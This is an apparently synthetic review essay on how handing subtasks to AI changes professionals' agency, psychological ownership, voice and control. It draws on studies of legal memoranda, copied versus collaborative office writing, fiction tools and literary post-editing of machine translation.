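# Dividing Work Between Professionals and AI: Ownership, Expression and Control

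## What professional agency means and how AI can reduce it

Professional agency is a practitioner's power to make choices, take positions and influence how their own work is done. AI can affect this power because AI systems often take over parts of a job and leave the rest to a person. For example, a translator may correct a machine's first version, or a programmer may review code that an AI agent wrote. In law, *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes AI as a research tool that has also become, with caveats, a semi-autonomous drafter of briefs and contracts. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports that 20 of the 22 legal professionals interviewed used commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Professionals who divide work with AI usually keep the job title and the liability, but how much agency they keep depends on which parts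 of the work the AI does.

### One memorandum, two divisions of labor

In a memorandum of law, a lawyer explains to a judge why the statutes and earlier cases favor her client. Producing one involves six subtasks, or parts that can be assigned separately: researching the law, outlining the argument, drafting, revising, checking every citation against its source, and signing. If the whole task takes ten hours, AI could do five of them in either of the two ways below, which use invented but plausible hours.

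| Subtask | Hours | If AI researches and checks | If AI writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 3 | AI | Lawyer |
| Outline | 1 | Lawyer | AI |
| Draft | 3 | Lawyer | AI |
| Revision | 1 | Lawyer | AI |
| Checking | 2 | AI | Lawyer |
| Signature | under a minute | Lawyer | Lawyer |

If AI does the research and checking, the lawyer builds the argument and writes every sentence, relying on cases she has never opened. If one of them doesn't exist, she won't discover that in her own five hours of work. If AI does the writing instead, she has read the cases, so she can see where the draft overstates one, and she can refuse to sign. But the AI chose the order of the points, the concessions and the tone.

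Courts make no allowance for this difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations fabricated by a chatbot. Their fault was failing to verify the citations. In 2024 the American Bar Association applied the profession's existing duties, including competence and candor, to generative tools. So the lawyer who put more of herself into the text also runs the greater risk. AI did half the work in both cases, so its share of the work is a poor guide to either lawyer's position.

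### Six things that can come apart

Several different losses tend to go under the one word "agency". The memorandum helps to pull them apart.

This section's definition of professional agency follows *What is agency?* (Eteläpelto, Vähäsantanen and colleagues, 2013), which says professionals exercise agency when they "influence, make choices, and take stances on their work and professional identities". A later review, *Emerging conceptualisations on professional agency and learning* (Eteläpelto, 2017), reports three components identified by survey research: influencing at work, contributing to work practices, and negotiating one's professional identity, meaning one's interests, goals and ethical commitments at work. Eteläpelto also resists treating agency as a fixed trait, since an employer who did so would select agentic people and leave working conditions alone. A law partner who wrote her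 firm's rules on AI and chose to have AI draft a memorandum has exercised a good deal of professional agency, even though she may feel nothing for the text, while an associate who typed every word has exercised very little if the firm gave her the argument and the template.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), trace it to motives such as the wish to be effective and the need for a sense of self. People develop the feeling by controlling a thing, knowing it closely and putting themselves into it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI and behavior change, calls these three routes perceived control, intimate knowledge and self-investment. AI can close one route and leave the others open. For example, a lawyer whose AI does the writing still knows the cases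 closely but has invested little in the prose. The feeling doesn't require any power over the work, since an associate can feel that a memorandum is hers even if a partner can discard it. But it still matters in practice. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that if people feel less attachment to AI-assisted text, and less responsibility for it, writing tools may be trading authorship for efficiency.

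Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its result. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, separates a background feeling of control during an act from the explicit judgment "I did that". Neither reliably tracks whether the person caused the result. Many buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing, because the lights run on timers, and most people who press them never notice. A lawyer could similarly believe that a "more assertive" slider in a drafting tool was changing the text when it did nothing. Feeling and judgment can also disagree. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found no sign of the background feeling for the final outcome of an instruction to a computer, yet people judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was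 specific. The tasks were far simpler than legal drafting, but if the result carries over, a lawyer who prompts an AI for a memorandum may judge that she produced it without having felt that she was producing it.

Authorship is the claim to have made a work. People can make this claim, for example by signing, without feeling that they own the work. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that users of an early language model did not consider themselves the owners of its text but refrained from crediting the AI in public. People can also control a work without claiming authorship. A partner can dictate the structure, strike half the sentences and leave her name off so that the associate gets the credit.

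Expressiveness is the room a practitioner has to put their own voice, style or interpretation into the work. A standard court form leaves a lawyer almost none, although she fills in every box herself and can decline to file it. The lawyer whose AI does the research and checking has plenty of room for expression but little control over whether the memorandum is true. In law, however, a change in style can easily change the substance. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman give "will" and "shall" as an example of a small rewording that can have significant legal consequences, so an AI tool allowed only to polish the style may alter the argument.

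Control is the actual ability to direct, change or stop the work, as distinct from the feeling of having that ability. A rough test is whether the court would have received a different memorandum if the lawyer had wanted one. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) uses "control" to mean the *felt* ability to direct a creative process, so its ratings are evidence of how people felt, but not of what they could have changed. A bored lawyer who catches one false citation and strikes it out has control in the sense that matters to the client, but little or no ownership or expressiveness.

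### Execution, initiative and decision rights

Task allocation is the assignment of subtasks to people and machines. Human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, calls it function allocation. "The AI does the draft" describes only execution, the carrying out of the subtask. An allocation also includes initiative and decision rights. The person or machine with the initiative starts the subtask, frames the question and proposes the options. The person with the decision right has the recognized authority to accept, reject or change the result, regardless of who or what carried out the work.

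Suppose a lawyer asks an AI for a draft on a point she has chosen. The AI does the drafting, but she has decided when to act and what to argue. Now suppose the AI monitors the court's docket, detects that the other side has filed a motion, and leaves a finished reply in her inbox. She can still reject it, but she did not choose when to respond or what to argue. Her task has changed from deciding what to say to judging whether the draft is acceptable.

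Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, gives a psychological reason to distinguish between these. Kong argues that research on the sense of agency has mostly measured control over bodily movements and their outcomes, and has neglected the experience of originating a decision and committing to it. Generative AI can influence people at that earlier stage. A lawyer who picks one of three arguments proposed by an AI has made a choice, but among options she did not come up with. Kong's account is a conceptual proposal whose predictions still need to be tested.

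Having the right to decide is also different from being answerable for the decision. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026), a study of software engineers, defines the allocation of agency by who holds decision authority and who is answerable for the reasons at each stage. Usually one person has both roles, but not when a firm lets its software decide which cases to cite and the court holds the signing lawyer answerable for them.

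Most subtasks can be labeled automated, augmented or reserved, according to how the work is divided between AI and people. The labels come from a division of labor for auditing AI systems in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). AI does an automated subtask without a person reviewing each output. In an augmented subtask, AI proposes and a person decides. A person does a reserved subtask without AI help. The labels work best on small pieces of work. For example, research for the memorandum might consist of an automated search, an augmented selection of the relevant cases and a reserved reading of the two that matter most.

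The labels leave out two things. They don't show who initiates a subtask, since either the lawyer or the system may start an augmented one. They also describe the planned division of work, which can differ from what happens in practice. If the lawyer has twenty minutes to review forty citations, checking is labeled augmented but is close to automated, because she holds the decision right but lacks control. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes that organizations keep a record of the tasks an agent receives, its level of authority and the points at which people review or override it. Such a record would document the plan, but learning about the practice would also require measuring how often people override the agent and how long they spend reviewing its work first.

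### How agency shrinks

When the AI writes the first draft, the lawyer decides what to change in it rather than what to argue. Wang and Pushkarna attribute this shift to anchoring, in which a polished first version influences later thinking and keeps revisions close to the AI's choices. If, for example, the draft leads with the argument that the claim came too late, the lawyer improves that argument and misses a stronger one, that the court has no jurisdiction, which might have occurred to her had she started from a blank page. Checking the draft would not reveal the omission, because nothing in the draft is wrong.

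A professional may also approve work without leading it. Respondents who described work they disowned had done this, according to a survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026). She still has the right to decide, but she uses it to click "accept". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. A better system may well increase the bias, because after finding forty-nine sound citations she may only glance at the fiftieth.

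Diligence does not help when the person cannot understand the output. If the memorandum depends on a statistical analysis that the lawyer cannot follow, she can only accept the analysis whole or leave it out, however many times she reads it. She cannot fix it, and she also cannot come to own it by knowing it closely.

Deskilling reduces agency more slowly. It is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine now does the work that exercised it. A lawyer with twenty years of research experience can hand research to AI this week and judge the result well. After some years of doing this, she may judge it less well, and a junior lawyer who has never done research lacks the experience to judge it. This loss is easy to miss because the subtask is labelled "augmented" throughout. Both junior and senior engineers in the study by Feng and colleagues worried about losing their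 own skills this way.

Finally, someone else may impose the division of work. A firm might buy a drafting tool, switch it on by default and budget fewer hours for each memorandum. Even if the lawyer would have chosen the same arrangement and produced the same document, she has less professional agency when the firm decides for her, because professional agency includes influence over how one's work is done. Feng and colleagues concluded that organizational policies, more than individual preferences, set the limits of engineers' agency. If that holds in other professions, advising individuals to use AI thoughtfully can have only a limited effect.

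### The case for handing work over

Giving subtasks to AI can also increase a professional's agency. A lawyer who no longer formats citations or assembles exhibits has more time to consider whether the motion is worth filing, which is a bigger decision than any she makes in writing it.

*Designing AI Systems that Preserve and Promote Human Creative Agency* (Barak-Medina, 2025) recommends designing AI to complement people's skills. Such AI can strengthen their motivation and sense of ownership, and the better it works, the more it can help. AI that does the same work as the person competes with them and is likely to weaken both. To find complementary uses in screenwriting, Barak-Medina divides the process into steps, from premise to rewriting, and rates how well people and AI perform each step and how close it is to the core of the writer's creative experience. The steps to hand over are those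 that AI does well and in which the writer has little creative stake. The ratings are illustrative estimates, not measurements from working writers.

The argument is sound only if professionals can spend the freed hours on the larger choices. If a firm responds to the saving by assigning twice as many memoranda, the lawyer loses those hours. The argument also depends on a good way to tell which steps are routine, and tedium is a bad one. Barak-Medina suggests using AI to evaluate a finished draft, which is part of a rewriting stage that writers find less desirable. The nearest equivalent in the memorandum is checking the citations. That takes two dull hours and involves none of the lawyer's voice, but it is also the subtask in which she would find out that a case does not exist.

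## Office writing: copying AI text compared with working on it

A chatbot can produce passable versions of most office writing, such as announcements, reports and routine emails. A worker can paste in the result, or she can use the AI to develop her own ideas. Either way, she has the right to change the text and answers for it under her own name. Experiments suggest that people feel quite differently about the work in the two cases, and that this depends less on how hard they worked than on who supplied the content.

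### The copying experiment

Yidan Yin, a management researcher at Penn State, and colleagues compared copying AI text with working on it in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) is the university's account of the experiment. The team recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them writing tasks that resembled their daily work.

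For the first task, one group wrote without AI, another used AI to develop their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted the AI's response. For the second task, everyone wrote without AI. After each task, participants rated their psychological ownership of the text, how meaningful the work felt, and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do such a task without AI. They also rated their enjoyment of the task and their satisfaction with the outcome. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

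After the first task, people who had copied AI text reported nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written unaided, and their self-efficacy and sense of meaning were each nearly 10% lower. People who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from the unaided writers. But those who copied enjoyed the task more and liked the outcome more, by up to 29%. An employer who only asked staff whether they liked the tool would therefore get the best reviews for copying, even though it lowered ownership, self-efficacy and sense of meaning the most.

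When people who had copied AI text returned to writing unaided, their enjoyment and satisfaction dropped sharply. Their satisfaction with the second text was 21% lower than that of people who had written both texts unaided. Earlier collaboration with AI protected people against this drop. Self-efficacy and meaning also stayed low after copying. Tkacik does not list ownership among the declines that persisted, which would make sense because people feel ownership of a particular text, and the former copiers had written every word of the second one.

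Yin suggests that copying makes people reluctant to go back to manual work and aware that AI could replace them. They may instead have been comparing their own prose with the polished text they had just pasted in, which could lower their satisfaction even if copying hadn't made their second text any worse. The second task came minutes after the first, so the experiment shows that the effects outlast one task but doesn't show whether they last a week.

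The copiers had no control over their text because the researchers had told them to copy. An office worker who pastes in a chatbot's reply is usually free to rewrite it, so she has control in principle. The experiment estimates what she loses if she never rewrites the replies.

### Postcards and essays: the earlier experiments

Draxler and colleagues ran their ghostwriter experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In the first, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways: they wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose among three AI drafts, or received one. They then rated who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". They placed the texts from all three AI methods much closer to "AI" than the ones they wrote themselves. Editing gave people a stronger sense of control over the content than choosing or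 receiving a draft, but the researchers found no difference in ownership among the three methods. With only 30 participants, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

Participants filled in an author field when they posted the cards online, and for each AI method, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. In the second experiment, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. When the researchers attributed a card to a fictional human ghostwriter, Sasha, 79 credited a human writer. People are evidently much more willing to credit an AI when the form lists it as an option, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Feelings of ownership were only weakly correlated with crediting the AI (0.24).

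Later work supports this distinction between feeling that a text is one's own and disclosing AI use, and helps explain it. In the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, willingness to disclose AI use depended heavily on the audience and on local norms. Some respondents were proud of their work but hid the AI's part in it because they feared colleagues would assume they had done nothing. A worker's silence about AI is therefore poor evidence that she feels the text is hers.

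Studies differ on whether matching AI text to a writer's personal style increases their sense of ownership. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of some participants' writing and found no effect on ownership. The newer *Who Owns the Text?* reports a 2026 experiment on professional writing with 176 people, in which AI help lowered ownership by about one point on a seven-point scale and matching the AI's style to the writer's restored about 0.43 points. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Draxler's comparison group received ordinary GPT-3 text but believed it was personalized, so the experiment compared real personalization with a placebo.

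In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied how much text the AI offered at a time. In 2023, 131 people from the community around a US university health system each wrote three short argumentative essays: one unaided, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggestions from GPT-3. Writers could insert one, edit it, or dismiss them all.

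| Change from unaided writing | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership (20-point scale) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Satisfaction (20-point scale) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Influence of the AI (20-point scale) | +5.1 | +5.9 |
| Workload (20-point scale) | −0.2, not significant | −0.7, not significant |
| Text quality (7-point scale) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Number of edits | −334 | −795 |

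Unaided writers rated their ownership at about 19 out of 20. Paragraph suggestions lowered that rating by more than a quarter, even though they made the essays slightly better. Writers who received the suggestions had control, since they could freely dismiss every one, but they still felt that the essays were less theirs.

Dhillon and colleagues also report that quality fell when people went from paragraph suggestions back to unaided writing, which they read as a sign of over-reliance. Their design can't show this, because unaided writing was the only task that ever followed paragraph suggestions. The drop could be a harmful after-effect of the help or simply the result of no longer having it. The Yin experiment avoids this problem because everyone wrote the second text unaided and only their earlier experience differed.

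Dhillon's writers felt less ownership after working on the AI's text, while Yin's collaborators did not. This is probably because Yin's collaborators brought their own ideas and used the AI to develop them, whereas GPT-3 proposed what Dhillon's writers should say next in their essays. The participants and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a conjecture, but newer studies fit it. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared co-writing about gratitude with an AI to writing about it with scaffolding from the AI. People found co-writing easier, but credited more of the text to themselves when they had scaffolding. Among the co-writers, those who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership.

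The order of work may matter for the same reason. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health support. One participant, who called the effort about 50-50, felt most secure about ownership when they wrote a reply first and then had the AI strengthen it. Two others said they had mostly cleaned up text the system produced, and one of them wished for the reverse order. Comments from three people are thin evidence, but they suggest why people who split the work evenly with AI can differ in whether they feel like authors or proofreaders.

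### Tasks people owned and tasks they disowned

The experiments assigned people tasks they had no particular reason to care about, whereas Wei and colleagues asked people about their own tasks. In August 2026, they invited each respondent to describe two recent uses of AI, one whose result felt like their own and one whose result did not. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 49 described both. They recruited respondents through their professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, and acknowledge that the sample is biased. About 80% of respondents were white, most lived in the United States, and roughly two-thirds of those who reported how often they used AI used it many times a day.

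Respondents also rated whether they could have done each task without AI. For the task they owned, 42% answered "definitely yes", compared with 63% for the task they disowned. People felt more attached to the work for which they had needed the AI more, which is surprising if ownership comes from doing things oneself.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the result. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not illustrate them. They supplied the story and the vision, the AI produced the pictures, and they felt that the books were very much theirs. The tasks people disowned were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could easily do but preferred not to. Because the two percentages describe different kinds of work, they do not show that lacking a skill increases ownership, or that handing over a routine email causes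 a person to disown it. The gap is also modest in absolute terms, at about a dozen people, with fewer than 60 tasks described on each side.

Respondents' explanations mostly concerned who had led the work. One wrote of a task they didn't consider their own, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Leading meant deciding what the work was for, choosing which information mattered, and having the AI try again. A respondent who did this compared it to directing a human paralegal. Students in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* similarly reported keeping a sense of ownership when they set the goals, judged the AI's output, revised it in their own voice and could explain the final work.

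Bad drafts sometimes helped people feel that the writing was their own. One respondent felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", and another described disagreeing with a draft as part of their own thinking. A manager announcing a canceled project might not know what tone she wants until she reads a chatbot's cheerful version and realizes that she would rather be blunt. She then writes her own version in response. If disagreeing with drafts increases ownership, better models could reduce it, because people would find less to disagree with.

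People also did not feel that work was theirs when they did not understand what the AI had made. One respondent understood little of an AI-written codebase, would not call it their own work, and felt no responsibility for repairing it. This fits the view of Pierce and colleagues that knowing a thing closely is one way people come to feel they own it. The would-be illustrators felt ownership even though they lacked the skill to draw, perhaps because they could see whether a picture matched the story in their heads, while the programmer could not judge the code. Being able to judge the work may matter more for ownership than being able to produce it.

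### Does effort cause ownership?

These findings might suggest that people feel they own what they have worked hard on. In a related finding, known as the IKEA effect, people value a product more when they have assembled it themselves. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* applies this idea to AI as a hypothesis. If a system delivers a finished piece at one click, creators spend little mental effort and so may never feel that the piece is theirs. Some findings on writing are consistent with this hypothesis. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites work by Joshi and Vogel in which longer prompts were associated with more personal investment, and *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites evidence that people feel less ownership the less they write.

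But interest in the task could explain both the effort and the ownership. People may hand over the tasks they never cared about and work hard on the ones they did, in which case using AI would not have reduced their sense of ownership. One of Wei's respondents came close to saying this when they contrasted a task they had wanted to own with one they would rather not have had to do at all. In a correlational study covered by Asianet Newsable, people who questioned, adjusted or rejected AI suggestions felt more ownership of their ideas, but perhaps they pushed back because they already cared. Interest could also explain the link between longer prompts and ownership.

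Prior interest can't explain the experimental results, though. Participants in Yin's experiment did not choose whether to copy, and those in Dhillon's wrote both with and without help. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, assigned computing students to use either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group called 45% of the submitted code their own, against 81% in the other group. The students were partly estimating who had produced the code, so this is a weaker measure of feeling than those in the other experiments. Still, there is good evidence that using AI can itself lower people's sense of ownership, whatever they thought of the task beforehand.

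Yin's result doesn't establish that lost effort is the reason, because copying also removes every decision about the text and any need to understand it. Dhillon's experiment is more useful here because it measured workload. With paragraph suggestions, ownership fell by 5.7 points while reported workload fell by 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Even at the edge of the margin of error, workload would have fallen by only about 1.6 points. People apparently worked about as hard but felt much less ownership, although the workload score averages six ratings, including time pressure and frustration, and so could hide a larger change in effort alone. Similarly, editing a draft is more work than receiving one, but it did not detectably increase ownership in Draxler's postcard study.

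People may also put more effort into work they feel attached to. An article from the think tank Brookings describes an experiment in which people judged identical advertising slogans, some labeled as AI-made. Although the participants had not worked with an AI, the label alone slightly reduced how meaningful they found the task and had a larger effect on how much effort they wanted to contribute.

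People's prior attitudes seem to affect how much meaning and ownership they lose when they use AI. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on an experiment with 408 people, reports that AI use reduced both, but less among people with high job satisfaction. This may be surprising, since people who like their work might seem to have more to lose. Someone can like their job without caring about a particular memo, so the poster is only indirect evidence on this question.

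A cleaner test would ask people how much they care about a task, then randomly assign them to write unaided, collaborate with the AI or copy its text. It could also have some of the copiers retype the text by hand. Retyping takes effort but involves no choices, so if it increased people's sense of ownership, effort itself would matter. The present evidence supports only the narrower claim that people feel less ownership when the AI supplies the content and makes the choices, and that their prior interest helps determine which tasks they let it handle this way.

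### Owning a text that doesn't sound like you

Writers put more into a text than content and choices. In *TombWriter*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) studied a fiction tool that separates a story's plot from its wording. The writer sets a premise, creates characters and scenes, and builds each scene from "beats", short descriptions of what happens. The AI can propose the next beat by simulating the characters, or the writer can steer the AI toward an outcome or write the beat herself. The AI turns the beats into prose only at the end. Five experienced writers used the tool for three days on stories they chose and then gave interviews.

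All five writers claimed ownership of the result. One said that the story would not exist without them, and another that the premise and characters were theirs. Yet several said that their voice had disappeared. One said that the characters no longer spoke or acted as the writer had imagined. Another felt "really in control up until the last step", when the prose appeared. The writers' sense of control ended there, even though they could still edit or regenerate the prose.

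Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that ownership and voice are separate, and contrast their five writers with Draxler's participants, who mostly attributed AI text to the AI. But the five may not all have meant the same thing by ownership. One called the story "technically mine" and said using the tool had felt like watching it write. That sounds more like a claim of authorship than a feeling that the work was theirs. Another was reluctant to own prose that so obviously came from an AI.

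The distinction also appears in less literary writing. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) quotes a participant who said that an AI assistant had helped formulate most of the words but who put their own share at 80 to 85%, because the experiences were theirs. Others in the same study felt less ownership when the text did not reflect their personal style, and one of Wei's respondents disowned AI-written text that "sounded nothing like me". So voice contributes to ownership, although people can feel ownership of text that isn't in their own voice.

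A manager might decide what to tell her team about a missed deadline and have a chatbot word the message. She may feel that the message is hers, even though it wouldn't sound like her to her team. A tool trained on her old emails could make it sound like her. But if she also used the tool to come up with the content, her team would get a message in her style that contained none of her own thinking.

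## Translators and painters: starting from a machine-made version

Translators and painters have more to lose than writers of office memos when a machine supplies the first version. A memo can work in almost anyone's voice, but readers of a translated novel care how it sounds, and people who commission a painting care how it looks. Both groups have also had longer to get used to working with machines. Translators were correcting machine output well before chatbots existed, and some Chinese digital painters were already trying AI image tools in 2021.

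In post-editing, a human translator corrects a machine translation. An unaided translator reads the source, thinks of several ways to translate a sentence and picks one. A post-editor gets the source and the machine's version together and changes whatever she thinks needs changing. She can usually replace every word, so she holds the decision right, and the subtask is augmented. But the machine has the initiative, because she reads its proposal before forming her own.

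### One sentence, translated both ways

Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* describes one book as "some cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook, Nirvana for halfwits." In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had professional translators put passages of the novel into Italian, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a language model's draft.

| Version | Italian | Roughly, in English |
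| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | Uno scadente manuale di auto rivelazione per gonzi | A shoddy manual of self-revelation for suckers |
| GPT-3.5 | Una specie di manuale economico per l'illuminazione fai-da-te … | A kind of inexpensive manual for do-it-yourself enlightenment … |
| GPT-3.5, post-edited | Una specie di manuale a poco prezzo per raggiungere l'illuminazione … | A kind of low-priced manual for reaching enlightenment … |

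"Cheap" can refer to price or quality, and Atwood's sneer depends on quality. The unaided translator chose "shoddy", dropped Nirvana and kept the insult at the end. GPT-3.5 used the price meaning. By the paper's measure, the post-editor changed this sentence more than any other GPT-3.5 sentence they edited, but still kept the price meaning. The paper prints only the opening of the two AI-based versions, so it doesn't show how either one handled Nirvana.

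The example shows how a post-editor can rewrite a draft's words but keep its interpretation. It proves little, because it is a single sentence and different people produced the unaided and post-edited versions.

### The Vonnegut experiment

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, tested whether this happens often enough to make a translation less creative. They used "2BR02B", a 1962 story by Kurt Vonnegut. Four professional literary translators, two working into Catalan and two into Dutch, each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of the other half. The two translators in each language had opposite halves, so together they produced one complete unaided version and one complete post-edited version. Five other literary translators reviewed these versions and the raw machine translation without knowing which was which.

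The researchers considered a translation creative if it was both new and acceptable. To measure newness, two annotators marked 185 "units of creative potential" in the story, which are places that call for problem-solving, such as metaphors, puns, slang and cultural references. The reviewers then judged how each version handled each unit. A translation counted as a creative shift if it departed from the original by being vaguer or more specific, or by using a different image. A translation that reproduced the original image didn't count, even if it was good.

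To measure acceptability, the reviewers gave 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and awarded "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The score combines the two measures:

Creativity score = 100 × (creative shifts ÷ units of creative potential − (error points − kudos) ÷ words in the source)

For the unaided Catalan version, the reviewers counted an average of 82 shifts, 31 error points and 5 kudos. The story has 2,548 words, so the score is 100 × (82/185 − (31 − 5)/2,548), or about 43.

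| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalan, unaided | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine only | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, unaided | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, machine only | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

Post-edited translations scored lower than translations written from scratch, by 10 points in Catalan and 16 in Dutch. In both languages, about nine of those points came from having fewer creative shifts. The rest came from errors, which is surprising because a post-editor's job is to correct them. The same translators left two to three times as many error points in the text they corrected as in the text they wrote themselves.

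The weights in the formula are arbitrary. One creative shift adds about 0.54 points and one error point subtracts about 0.04, so a single shift offsets 13 minor errors. A reader who cared mostly about accuracy would give errors more weight. The ranking would still be the same, because the unaided versions had more shifts, fewer error points and more kudos in both languages. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a sentence contained an error, but all five ranked the unaided version first and the raw machine version last.

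Post-editing reduced typing more reliably than it reduced time. Keystrokes fell by more than half, but the Catalan translators took about 16% less time and the Dutch translators about 16% more. The Dutch pair had a lower opinion of the machine's output than the Catalan pair did, yet changed less of it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that the Dutch translators, who were new to post-editing, may have felt they had to preserve the draft. Formally, they had full control and could have discarded all of it.

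In interviews, the translators compared the machine's proposals to a corset and said that it is hard to depart from a finished version. One said, "if the machine can do it, then I am just the editor". They seem to have underestimated how much the machine's influence showed in their work. One expected readers to find their post-edited and unaided translations identical, but a reviewer had assumed that two different people had written them.

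All of this concerns older systems. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used neural machine translation, trained on novels, from before chatbots became widespread. It tended to translate figures of speech word for word. For example, when a character asks what man in his shoes wouldn't be happy, the Catalan translation refers to a man who came from his shoes. Correcting such a draft is a different job from revising a fluent one, so we shouldn't assume that the gap of 10 to 16 points holds for current models.

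### Post-editing with language models

Castaldo and colleagues tested whether the gap would shrink with language models. Each of their four literary translators translated one part of the Atwood excerpt from scratch and post-edited three other parts, each translated by a different model. One of the models was Mistral-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on fiction.

| Starting point | Total editing time (minutes) | Creative shifts per unit | Creativity score |
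| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (unaided) | 116 | 0.30 | 25.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 0.24 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on fiction | 87 | 0.30 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 0.32 | 26.5 |

Translators who started from a GPT-4 draft spent 44% less time editing, with no visible loss of creativity. Starting from a GPT-3.5 draft saved no time. Castaldo and colleagues speculate that more fluent drafts constrain a translator less.

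The researchers changed the formula, so their scores aren't comparable with the Vonnegut scores. They multiplied the rate of creative shifts by COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, whereas the Vonnegut study had reviewers count errors. COMET ranged only from 0.83 to 0.85, so differences in the score come almost entirely from the rate of shifts. If post-editors had let more errors through, as the Dutch pair did in the Vonnegut study, the score might well not have shown it. The researchers acknowledge that COMET may not capture literary quality, and say they lacked the time and resources for a human evaluation of errors.

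Some of the creativity in the post-edited versions also came from bad drafts. Atwood calls her cities "the pleeblands". Mistral-7B turned this into an ungrammatical "le plebe", roughly "the plebs", so the post-editor had to invent a name, "terre di plebelandia". Office workers likewise reported feeling more ownership when a chatbot's draft failed. Better drafts may therefore not always leave more room for the translator, because even if they constrain her less, they also give her fewer reasons to think of something else.

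Figurative language also caused problems in a later study. In *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing*, Dorst, Nas and Zeven (2026) gave six recent graduates in literary translation three excerpts from a spy novel, containing 69 metaphors in about 800 words. The Dutch drafts came from Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT (GPT-4). The researchers didn't mention their interest in metaphors until late in the interviews that followed.

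Each graduate changed more than a third of the metaphors and more than half of the multiword ones. ChatGPT had translated "get under his skin" literally, so the Dutch described an American crawling under a man's skin. All six graduates rewrote their drafts of that phrase, and no two chose the same wording. One wrote that the American got on the man's nerves, and another that the man was insensitive to the American's nagging. Overall, the graduates made about as many edits to ChatGPT's drafts as to the other two systems' drafts. The number of edits isn't a count of mistakes, though, because one graduate kept a wrong translation of "breaking cyphers" and another replaced a correct word.

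The interviews help explain how post-editors can have the right to reject a phrase but still lose control, because they can't come up with another one. The graduates said they could not "unsee" the machine's wording. They suspected that a phrase wasn't natural Dutch but could no longer think of what they would have said, and several began to doubt their own command of the language.

Pay also affected how much of the machine's text they changed. One graduate said that in paid post-editing they deliver a passable text that isn't their best work, and another said they would fix only the vocabulary if the fee were lower. Some of the machine's wording may therefore remain in published translations because clients didn't pay enough for translators to replace it.

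Dorst and colleagues report that the graduates found post-editing more work than translating from scratch, whereas Castaldo's translators were much quicker with GPT-4. Both findings can be right, because Dorst and colleagues had no unaided condition and people's sense of effort is an unreliable guide to the work involved. The translators in the Vonnegut study also found post-editing more demanding, although they typed and paused less. For people who enjoy translating, time spent correcting may feel longer than the same time spent writing.

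The three experiments involved fourteen translators in total, which is enough to show that skilled people can get stuck on a draft they dislike, but too few to measure how much post-editing reduces creativity. With two translators per language, one person's weakness at post-editing could account for much of the Vonnegut gap, and with four translators, similar scores are poor evidence that unaided and post-edited work are equally creative. Neither of the later studies tested anything newer than GPT-4, released in 2023.

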